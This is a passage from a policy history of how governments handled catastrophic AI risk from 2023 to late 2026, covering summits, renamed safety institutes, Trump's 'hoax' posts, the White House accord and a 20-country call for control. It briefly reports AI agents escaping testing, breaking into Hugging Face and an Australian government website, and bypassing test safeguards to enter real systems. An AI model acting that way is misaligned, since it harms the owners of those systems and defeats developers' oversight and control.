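The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further than Bletchley. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to say what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Ten governments and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

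In July 2024 the Labour party won the British election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, which was more than Sunak had offered. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in its legislative programme but introduced no bill. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, adopted a 50-point plan for growth through AI, written by Matt Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit.

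Governor Newsom of California gave a respectable reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that this would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, starts from the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He evidently accepted that threshold, so the cost of complying with the earlier bill probably mattered more to him. SB 53 does at least define "catastrophic risk" in law, and its definition includes a model evading its developer's control. The bar is low, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

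The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report on large training runs. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

The Paris summit opened on 10 February. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also advised suspicion when large established companies ask for safety rules, since the rules might serve the companies better than the public. Marc Andreessen had made roughly the same argument in 2023. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing declaration,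 but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the text did too little on national security, though many observers suspected Britain was avoiding a quarrel with Washington. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New names for the same work

Three days after the Paris summit ended, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute retreated from the language of safety but kept its work on catastrophic risks. It gave up the subjects that critics such as Timnit Gebru had wanted it to take more seriously.

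The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still continued to test models, on a voluntary basis, for whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it also began to study foreign systems, chiefly Chinese ones. The international network agreed in Seoul has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

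Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley had commissioned, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Governments were still funding a careful account of the risks but giving it little room in their meetings. The Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit, and it dealt mainly with how poorer countries could benefit from AI. The United States and Britain both signed the declaration this time, though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright.

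So the retreat was greatest in speeches and titles. The British institute survived its founding party's loss of power, and its American counterpart survived under a president who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy. The one substantial rule that disappeared was Biden's reporting duty, which his successor could revoke alone because Biden had created it by executive order.

### Why official interest fell

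Evidence and expert opinion do not explain the retreat, since both gave governments more reason for concern. Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 and used the attention to repeat his warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with modest training make biological weapons. GPT-4 had given officials no such reason to worry in 2023. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It asked for far more than the extinction statement had, and governments did little in response. Evidence and expert warnings may have been necessary to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda, but they were not enough to keep it there.

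Changes of government explain part of these shifts. Biden's order would presumably have survived if his party had won in 2024. But in Britain, the new governing party had promised stricter rules and then did less than it had promised. Macron, who was president throughout, signed the Bletchley Declaration and then hosted the summit where Vance dismissed AI safety. In California, the same governor vetoed one bill and signed the next.

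Rivalry with China did feel sharper. On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Technology shares fell steeply a week later, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. But he had already revoked Biden's order by then, and his party had promised to do so six months earlier. The scare explains the mood in Paris better than it explains the decision in Washington. The desire for economic growth fits more of the cases. Starmer's government badly needed growth, Macron wanted data centres, and by 2025 AI investment was large enough for both to compete over, as it had not been when Sunak announced his summit.

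A less flattering interpretation is that the turn was shallow from the start, the work of a few leaders and advisers who were alarmed by events and whose successors were not. The record partly supports this. The turn faded within 18 months wherever it depended on someone choosing to give a speech or set an agenda, but it mostly lasted where it had produced a law or an office with staff. The drug reformers of 1962 had won an act of Congress, and of the governments that turned in 2023, only the European Union had anything similar.

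### The summer and September of 2026

Trump signed a fuller AI order of his own in June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). It let companies voluntarily submit powerful models for government review before release, which is roughly what Sunak had obtained as a promise at Bletchley.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed further incidents in which AI had reached real outside systems during testing. In late September, OpenAI revealed that an agent had hacked an Australian government website, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), and Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after another escape.

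These events are closer to what Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event than ChatGPT's release was. They were sudden and did some harm to particular victims at particular times. They still fall short of his definition, which requires officials and the public to learn of an event simultaneously, because the companies knew first and chose when to tell everyone else. Nobody died, which may be why the incidents persuaded many technical people but few voters.

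Warnings then came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the post had been seen 175 million times by late September. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent. Hinton had waited until he left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and had then praised its conduct. Three years later, Hubinger could speak publicly about the danger of his own company's work while still employed there.

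On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay asking for slower AI development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and to the attack on Hugging Face by what he called a swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the US government for help with international coordination. Elon Musk supported them, and on Monday Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

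The companies had more to lose from a slower pace than from their proposals of 2023. Unlike the licence Altman had proposed, a slower pace would have affected work already under way, when the companies were seeking enormous sums from investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, it set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list remote dangers in prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of what executives feared. The request for a slower pace is better evidence, though every company that made it wanted its rivals to slow down as well.

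### The hoax and the accord

In his first reply, on 13 September, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By the next day he was calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

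He also asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Vance had warned in Paris that companies want safety rules because they profit from them. The two arguments contradict each other, since the same rule can hardly both enrich a company and bankrupt it, but either could serve as a reason to ignore the request.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) attributes the reaction to what AI had come to mean to the president: a race that America was winning, a building boom, a rising stock market, famous businessmen seeking his favour, and now a class of experts telling him no. The new element, in Basu's account, was that Trump saw the boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's reading of a motive, but it fits well with Trump's posts, in which he listed the danger among supposed hoaxes such as climate change,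 the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Share prices slipped that Monday at the prospect of slower construction, so he also had something real to protect.

The people he trusted were telling him much the same. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated campaign. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the risks were overblown. Anthropic, the loudest voice on the other side, was on bad terms with the administration. The Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

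That ban is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". The administration stopped a company from offering a model and reviews others before release, so it evidently thinks some models are dangerous. Trump boasted that he had already kept Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems to have objected less to the idea that AI could do harm than to the idea that it could escape human control, and to anyone else deciding how to respond.

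On 29 September Trump brought the executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and vaguely mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks thought the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. That report raises doubts about an agreement that relies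 on companies policing themselves.

The accord is voluntary, like the promises that Biden's staff obtained in July 2023, but Biden followed those promises with an order that required companies to report. Trump signed an order within hours of the accord, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that it requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". Most officials had avoided the term "superintelligence" in 2023. In fairness to Trump, Biden's order came 14 weeks after the promises, and by early December 2026 the accord was less than ten weeks old.

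### Governments that acted without Washington

Other governments acted without waiting for the White House. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission said that AI must remain under human control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders had proposed a stronger institution with powers of inspection, and Sunak had briefly wanted a watchdog too.

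The signatories wrote that they were acting because they had recently seen capable systems bypass test safeguards and enter real systems without permission. This is the best support for the evidence explanation since 2022, because governments cited what AI had done and not only what famous people feared. Half of the 20 countries, including Norway, Finland and South Africa, had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. But the wording is milder than the evidence might have justified. The signatories wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and left out "catastrophic", a word 28 countries had accepted in 2023.

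By the next day a 21st country had joined the call, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Most of the world's leading developers are in the United States and China. The rivalry explanation would predict this pattern, because governments with no leading developer to lose risk little by calling for mandatory testing. France had shown in 2023 how quickly a national champion can change a government's position.

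On 23 September the Security Council held another high-level meeting on AI. This time Altman and Amodei came in person, and Amodei named two major risks, loss of control and misuse for things like biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Bengio, now co-chair of a UN scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, governments cannot pool reports, and each company decides for itself what counts as an incident.

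France returned to the subject on 9 November, when nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration is much more specific than the one Britain had refused to sign in the same city 21 months earlier. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control "including during training and internal use", a stage that product rules in Europe and China largely do not cover. The signatories also explicitly named risks from "model misalignment, including loss of control", whereas the Bletchley negotiators had settled for "unintended issues of control". Google, Meta and xAI, which had signed Trump's accord, did not sign the declaration, and neither did the United States or China.

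António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He had already suggested a new UN body in 2023, so the change is more in the deadline than in his position.

### Britain abolishes its technology department

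Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and, within days, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that Sunak had created in February 2023. The breakup is almost an experimental test of the ownership explanation. If that explanation is right, losing the department should have made British ministers less concerned.

The government is moving AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the centre of government, science to the business department, and the Government Digital Service to the culture department, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce will serve the prime minister. Its purpose, according to the 24 July press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is to transform public services and unlock growth. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly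 to Burnham. The press release mentions the institute in one sentence near the end and does not mention catastrophic risk. The arrangement resembles that of April 2023, which also placed a taskforce devoted to growth close to the prime minister.

Outside experts were mostly unhappy. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an Institute for Government comment by Dunlop, argues that the department had just recovered from the disruption of being set up and could consider AI as a whole. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now has responsibilities split between two departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, and attention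 to the subject then surged in those same months.

Yet British ministers became more outspoken after the department closed. Burnham told the UN General Assembly that frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk" and offered Britain as an honest broker between rival powers. He hopes to secure a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, although the White House has reportedly told members not to interfere. Asked about Coxon's claim, Narayan, the minister in charge of an institute whose main work is testing, said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". He was more doubtful about extinction, which he thought would take "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic, and he worried more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sunak had taken much the same position in October 2023.

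So the British case counts against the simple form of the ownership explanation, as it did in 2023, when the push came from Sunak and not from his new department. Dunlop and Ball may still be right about what happens after a government becomes concerned. Without a responsible department, it may find it hard to turn that concern into a law, which somebody has to draft, defend and enforce.

### Stronger causes and a weaker response

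| Suspected cause | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from scientists | Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement | Bengio as co-chair of a UN panel, and researchers still employed by the companies |
| A public departure | Hinton leaves Google and says it behaved responsibly | Coxon, after leaving Anthropic, says people building AI fear it could kill everyone |
| Company appeals | Licences for models not yet built | A slower pace for work under way |
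| Incidents | A few worrying test results | AI agents break into real outside systems |
| National leaders | Sunak and Biden are receptive | Burnham and the leaders of some 20 other countries are receptive, and Trump is hostile |
| Ownership | A new British department with almost no experts, and no American office for the risk | Testing bodies in both countries, and no British department |

Almost every suspected cause of the 2023 turn was at least as strong in 2026, and most were much stronger. If their effects had simply added up, Washington would have done more than it did under Biden. It did less, and the obvious difference is the president. Biden and Sunak heard the warnings from people they were inclined to believe. Trump heard them from a company he was feuding with and from experts he distrusted. Huang and Sacks, who had the kind of access to him that people raising the alarm had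 to Biden and Sunak in 2023, assured him that there was little to fear.

A good objection is that acting had also become more expensive. The 2023 measures spared every model on the market, and AI was not yet a main support of American growth. A Democratic president facing the 2026 stock market might also have settled for promises. Even the friendliest governments stopped at declarations that autumn, which suggests that cost was holding back others besides Trump. But cost does not explain why he called the danger a hoax when he could have accepted it and cited the economy as his reason for not acting, as Starmer's ministers more or less had. Nor does it explain why he refused Altman's request for international coordination, which would have spread the cost across all the competitors, including China. A president worried only about falling behind would have had some reason to explore it.

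## How participants, journalists and scholars explain the earlier neglect

While governments were neglecting catastrophic AI risk, hardly anybody in office had to explain why. The explanations came after ChatGPT, from former advisers, campaigners, journalists and academics. Most of them had taken part in the events or wanted something from the next government. Many were trying to explain the 2023 turn or the retreat after it, so readers often have to infer their views on the earlier years.

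### Two advisers from Downing Street

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020, had followed the debate about AI since 2000. Before entering government, he wrote about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, in a blog post called *On the referendum #31*. In *Snippets 10*, published in March 2023 about a week after GPT-4 came out, he blamed the neglect mainly on inattention. He wrote that people in power knew very little about what was happening inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because they had not made it a priority or built contacts there. He added that many of the best technical people had left government, including some from GCHQ. He also blamed the heads of the companies, who he said had "mostly NOT told" people in power "what they really think".

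Some of his evidence is first-hand. In January 2020 he started a data science team for the prime minister's office, partly to help it deal with AI. He says Johnson sidelined the team and Liz Truss moved it out of the office on her first day. He also recalls that when he urged people in 2019 to take the leading laboratories seriously, many supposed experts told him not to listen to the laboratories. This supports the expert explanation, because the experts he describes were discouraging someone who entered Downing Street that July.

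Cummings was hostile to Johnson. He was part of the group that pushed Johnson out, and he spent the first half of the same post mocking Johnson's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry about lockdown parties. His own record also weakens his explanation. Johnson made his joke about terminators at the United Nations two months after Cummings arrived, so the prime minister was joking about extinction while his most powerful adviser took AI safety seriously. The pandemic is a fair excuse for what the two men left undone after early 2020, but the speech came before it. A simple form of the advocacy explanation, that nobody worried about AI had got near a prime minister, is therefore wrong for Britain.

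His diagnosis proved more accurate than his forecast. He wrote that Whitehall could not act fast on AI unless the prime minister made it a top personal priority and there was new money. The best hope, he thought, was to appoint somebody who reported directly to the prime minister, as with vaccines in 2020. He considered this unlikely, but within three months Sunak had announced £100 million, called a summit and appointed Ian Hogarth on almost exactly those terms. The money came first, when the taskforce was still meant to promote growth, so Sunak's personal attention probably made the difference.

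James Phillips, who worked in Downing Street as one of Cummings's "weirdos and misfits", gives the clearest account of private warnings. He recalls in *Mind games* (The Spectator, 2023) that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, who thought they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because their systems did things they could not understand or predict, and his team "grew increasingly concerned".

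If his memory is right, some people in Downing Street were worried before the public turn and kept it to themselves, as the ridicule explanation predicts. But he does not say that embarrassment kept them quiet, nor does he date the conversations or say whether anyone passed the warnings to a minister. The article appeared four days before the Bletchley summit and argued for outside audits and limits on computing power, so he had a reason to present the danger as something insiders had long known.

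Phillips also co-wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report that Tony Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative party, published jointly that June. It blames the way the government took advice. Neural networks had been out of favour until about a decade earlier, particularly in Britain, so the senior professors whom ministers consulted were often not experts in them. The experts worked for companies. As a result, the report says, the government's advisory bodies did not notice the transformer, the neural network design on which ChatGPT depends, or its use in language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The report compares this to the 1940s, when molecular biologists were about to take over the study of the nature of life from biochemists.

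This more precise version of the expert explanation holds that governments listened to experts whose knowledge was out of date. It would explain why a change of mind by Hinton and Bengio mattered so much, since they had kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable. As a remedy, Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed dissolving the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, and giving more weight to leading technology companies. Those companies could have conflicts of interest, a problem the proposal partly recognised by also calling for a national laboratory to give ministers independent advice.

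They also overstate the case when they write that the government's latest AI strategy made little or no mention of artificial general intelligence. The 2021 strategy had briefly acknowledged the long-term risk. Better advisers might have made that warning more urgent, but ignorance alone does not explain why the government did so little about it.

### What worried people say about themselves

People who had feared an AI catastrophe for years also asked what had gone wrong. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time reader of the web forum LessWrong wondered why nobody had prepared plans, slogans or policy contacts for the day the public started listening. The reader thought twenty years was long enough to train a generation of people and place them in key policy jobs "like sleeper cell agents", and suggested the Federalist Society, a network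 of conservative American lawyers, as a model.

Several replies conceded the point. One contributor thought the movement had many more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged others from seeking a wide audience. Another had expected the movement's demands to grow stronger gradually as more people were persuaded, and regretted not having "huge asks" ready when opinion shifted suddenly. Some people who had long feared catastrophe have since admitted being too pessimistic about governments, particularly from about 2018 to 2021. They say this was partly because they knew of no policy that seemed likely to help and distrusted colleagues who sought influence without knowing what to do with it.

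That reason supports both the levers and advocacy explanations. The two obstacles may have sustained each other, because campaigners with no policy to propose stay away from ministers, and ministers who never meet campaigners do not commission proposals. But a reporting rule based on computing power was feasible by 2021, so part of the problem was that few people had worked on designing one.

Other replies disputed the premise. A member of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, said he had expected the surge of interest. At a rich person's party in 2022, before ChatGPT, he noticed that well-connected guests were growing much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work, ran a competition for written arguments about AI risk, and held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. Another contributor said that the movement had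 been tiny, that any media plan would have become outdated every couple of years, and that voters cared far more about the economy and health care. A third thought the public response in 2023 had gone well because of 20 years of groundwork.

The admissions on the forum explain why so few people tried to influence governments, but not why those few achieved so little. One example in the thread is Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown centre from which several of Biden's AI officials came, who had co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's AI research plan in 2016. Officials in Washington also listened to MIRI and Dario Amodei that year.

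These admissions deserve some weight because they are unflattering, but less than such admissions usually would, because people on LessWrong gain respect by admitting mistakes. The idea that better preparation would have moved governments is also comforting, because it implies that the movement could have controlled the outcome.

### The funded network

That October, journalists described something close to what the LessWrong reader had wished for. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Bordelon's evidence. The three senators leading the Senate's inquiry into AI under Chuck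 Schumer, the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay for such posts.

Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest, and that attention to distant risks would keep Congress from passing rules that affected companies immediately. Lazzaro calls the influence covert. For comparison, she puts the combined federal lobbying bill of five big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta) at just under $69 million for 2022. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI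 at more than $330 million. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the companies' figure covers one year and every subject they lobbied on, while the foundation's covers several years and includes research. Still, the field was small, and the foundation was clearly a major funder in it.

Laurie Clarke, also of Politico, wrote the London version, arguing that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. Byline Times (2023) reported that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Paul Christiano, later an adviser to the British taskforce, worked at the time. Christiano was also a technical adviser to the foundation and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's research centre, a partner of the British government for the summit. The department did not respond when asked whether Christiano still had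 a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, reported that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in 2017 and again in 2022 in the company of Matt Clifford, who organised the summit.

These ties were real, and some raise concerns about conflicts of interest, but they explain the earlier neglect badly. If the network's money caused the turn, the neglect should have ended when the funding began, yet Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI six years before Bletchley. The Washington lobby was too new to have started the turn. Matsakis found that one of its think tanks had launched in August 2023, that another had begun publishing in late September, and that the Center for AI Safety had only recently registered its first federal lobbyist. By then Sunak had announced the summit and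 the White House had obtained its voluntary commitments. We would expect this order if concern came first and drew the advocates in.

The results also fit poorly with strong claims about the network's power. Its fellows were concentrated in Congress, which passed no general AI law, while the measures that did cover catastrophic risk came from the White House. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile account, attributes much of Biden's order to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy. Matheny had become RAND's head in 2022. LessWrong contributors cite him as proof that people worried about AI risk had worked in government, and critics see RAND under him as part of an infiltration. If RAND did help with the text, it probably shaped the order's details more than Biden's decision to act.

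The network's members and defenders have answered only some of this. Two of the think tanks did not reply to Matsakis. Eric Gastfriend, who had founded a third group, said he was paying for it himself, and Daniel Colson, who ran a fourth, said his first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Colson, once a leader in effective altruism, had also tried to distance himself from it. The charge of secrecy has a better answer, because Open Philanthropy published a section on personal relationships with its OpenAI grant, and The Citizens links to it. When David Sacks revived the accusation in 2025, Roytburg (2025) quoted a defender of effective altruism who laughed at the idea that a movement saving 50,000 lives a year was a cult. That reply does not address whether one donor should pay for so many of the people who advise legislators.

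The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes much the same complaint as Timnit Gebru, that existential concerns often overshadowed the harm companies were already doing. On this view, governments that ignored catastrophic risk before 2023 had not neglected anything that deserved their time. The institute campaigns for stronger rules on those companies, so it had lost some of ministers' attention to its rivals.

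### Scholars and policy analysts

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues study the same community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, such as the 2022 writing competition, held it together, and how its members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. These activities mostly recruited and trained people who were already interested, which may be why governments saw little of the community before its members started taking policy jobs.

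In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that three stories about AI narrow what governments think they can do. Their examples are MIRI's case that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded. They argue that all three treat AI's course as largely settled, whether towards disaster, abundance or entrenched injustice. One text is a small sample of each camp, and all three date from 2022 or later, so the paper cannot directly explain the earlier neglect.

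Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Each then had money and promises to protect, which made it hard to change course. A government that believes AI is inevitable has a strong reason to develop it early and little reason to consider slowing down. The study supports the rivalry explanation with evidence from the years of neglect, though the documents were written for the public and may not reflect what officials thought.

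*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman of GovAI, narrates British policy over the same years. It dates worry about catastrophic risk in Britain to around 2012 and shows Parliament and its advisers repeatedly choosing other subjects. In 2016 a House of Commons committee was concerned about bias and wanted more study before any regulation. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised against overarching rules in 2017. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Lords had heard the argument and judged it wrong or premature, which again fits the expert explanation better than the ridicule explanation.

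This history also gives some support to the second half of the advocacy explanation, that people concerned with bias and rights set the agenda. However, Ritchie and his colleagues write that ministers also wanted to show that Britain was open for business after the Brexit vote, and that light rules on AI became a way to do it. Theresa May's government called its approach "agile" and Johnson's called a similar one "pro-innovation". The paper ends by proposing a regulator for the most advanced AI, and its account of a government that keeps waiting suits that proposal. GovAI has also received grants from Open Philanthropy.

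Anton Leicht of KIRA, a German think tank on AI policy, concludes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window that opened after ChatGPT was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Safety advocates asked for rules about systems that did not yet exist. Such rules bring paperwork and lost opportunities at once, but their benefits can't be seen for years. Advocates also had to describe the dangers vividly to justify the rules. Some officials came to overestimate how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and trust in the advocates suffered when early tests suggested that the risk was still limited.

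Leicht is writing about 2022 to 2024, but his argument about costs and benefits applies even more strongly to 2016 or 2021, when the harms were further off. If it is right, governments neglected the risk for an ordinary political reason, and expert advice would not have been enough without visible danger. He thought advocates might have done better to wait for more tangible risks, when opponents would find it harder to make AI safety a partisan issue. Tangible incidents came in the summer of 2026, and Trump still called the danger a hoax. Leicht's recommendation to favor public institutions over early regulation has held up better, since the British and American testing bodies both outlived the governments that created them.

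In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes government attention to AI safety as rising and falling. After the 2025 Paris summit, she listed changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of competition as possible reasons for the latest drop. She advised colleagues to prepare proposals for the next rise, which she thought an AI incident might bring.

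The New Statesman (2026) describes a case of competing priorities. In 2023 Sunak had Hassabis brief him on whether AI was an existential threat. In November 2024 Hassabis spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet, whose members had spent two months struggling with spending cuts, and the magazine dates the government's commitment to AI from that meeting. Ministers needed different things from him on the two occasions. Before 2023, however, official interest in catastrophic risk did not rise and fall in a comparable way. It stayed low, with brief exceptions in 2016 and 2021, so Whittlestone's account is better at describing what happens after a subject reaches the agenda than what keeps it off.

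### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | Main cause | Evidence | The author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Inattention and a lack of technical talent in government | His time in Downing Street and contacts in the laboratories | A feud with Johnson, and his own record in office |
| Phillips, in The Spectator | Private warnings that led to no public action | Conversations with unnamed researchers | Wanted regulation at the Bletchley summit |
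| Macon-Cooney and colleagues | Advice from the wrong experts | Official advisers missed language models | Wanted a national laboratory and new advisory teams |
| *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* | Worried people made no plans for reaching the public or governments | Contributors' own recollections | Members of the movement they were judging |
| Politico, as told by Lazzaro | Does not explain the neglect, but credits donors and fellows with the new attention | Names of offices and funders | None known |
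| *From Turing to Tomorrow* | A focus on present harms and growth after Brexit | Official documents | Proposes a new regulator |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Stories that make AI's course look settled | One text from each of three camps | Favour a more pragmatic approach than any camp's |
| Leicht | Visible costs and distant benefits | The fate of laws and institutions, 2022 to 2024 | Works in AI policy |
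| Whittlestone | Shifting priorities | The change between the Bletchley and Paris summits | Advises governments on extreme risks |

Some of the differences between these accounts are matters of emphasis, but four concern facts. Cummings says the heads of AI companies mostly kept their real views from officials, while Phillips and his co-authors say people in the industry had warned privately of major risks. Both could be true if the warnings came from employees rather than their bosses. Cummings also says that by March 2023 people had been briefing Downing Street for months, which makes it more likely that he was complaining about an earlier period.

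Macon-Cooney and colleagues found almost nothing about general AI in official strategies, but according to the GovAI history, the 2021 strategy proposed work on extreme risks. The documents support GovAI's account. The LessWrong reader thought the movement had placed nobody in policy, but Matheny had worked in government under Obama and Biden, and Cummings had brought an interest in AI safety into Downing Street. Lazzaro describes the network as covert, though parts of it were on Open Philanthropy's website.

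Ministers' own testimony is thinner. Sunak has talked at length about 2023 but little about the years before it, when he was chancellor and then a backbencher. He also has a possible conflict of interest, because his post at Anthropic is paid, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs.

### When the files will open

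Official papers could test several of these claims, but most are still closed. British government records normally go to the National Archives and open after 20 years. The files behind Johnson's United Nations speech should appear around the start of 2040, those on the 2021 strategy around 2042, and those on the white paper and the Bletchley summit around 2044. Departments can withhold papers on security or foreign relations for longer. Anyone can make a freedom of information request before then, but officials may refuse to release advice to ministers.

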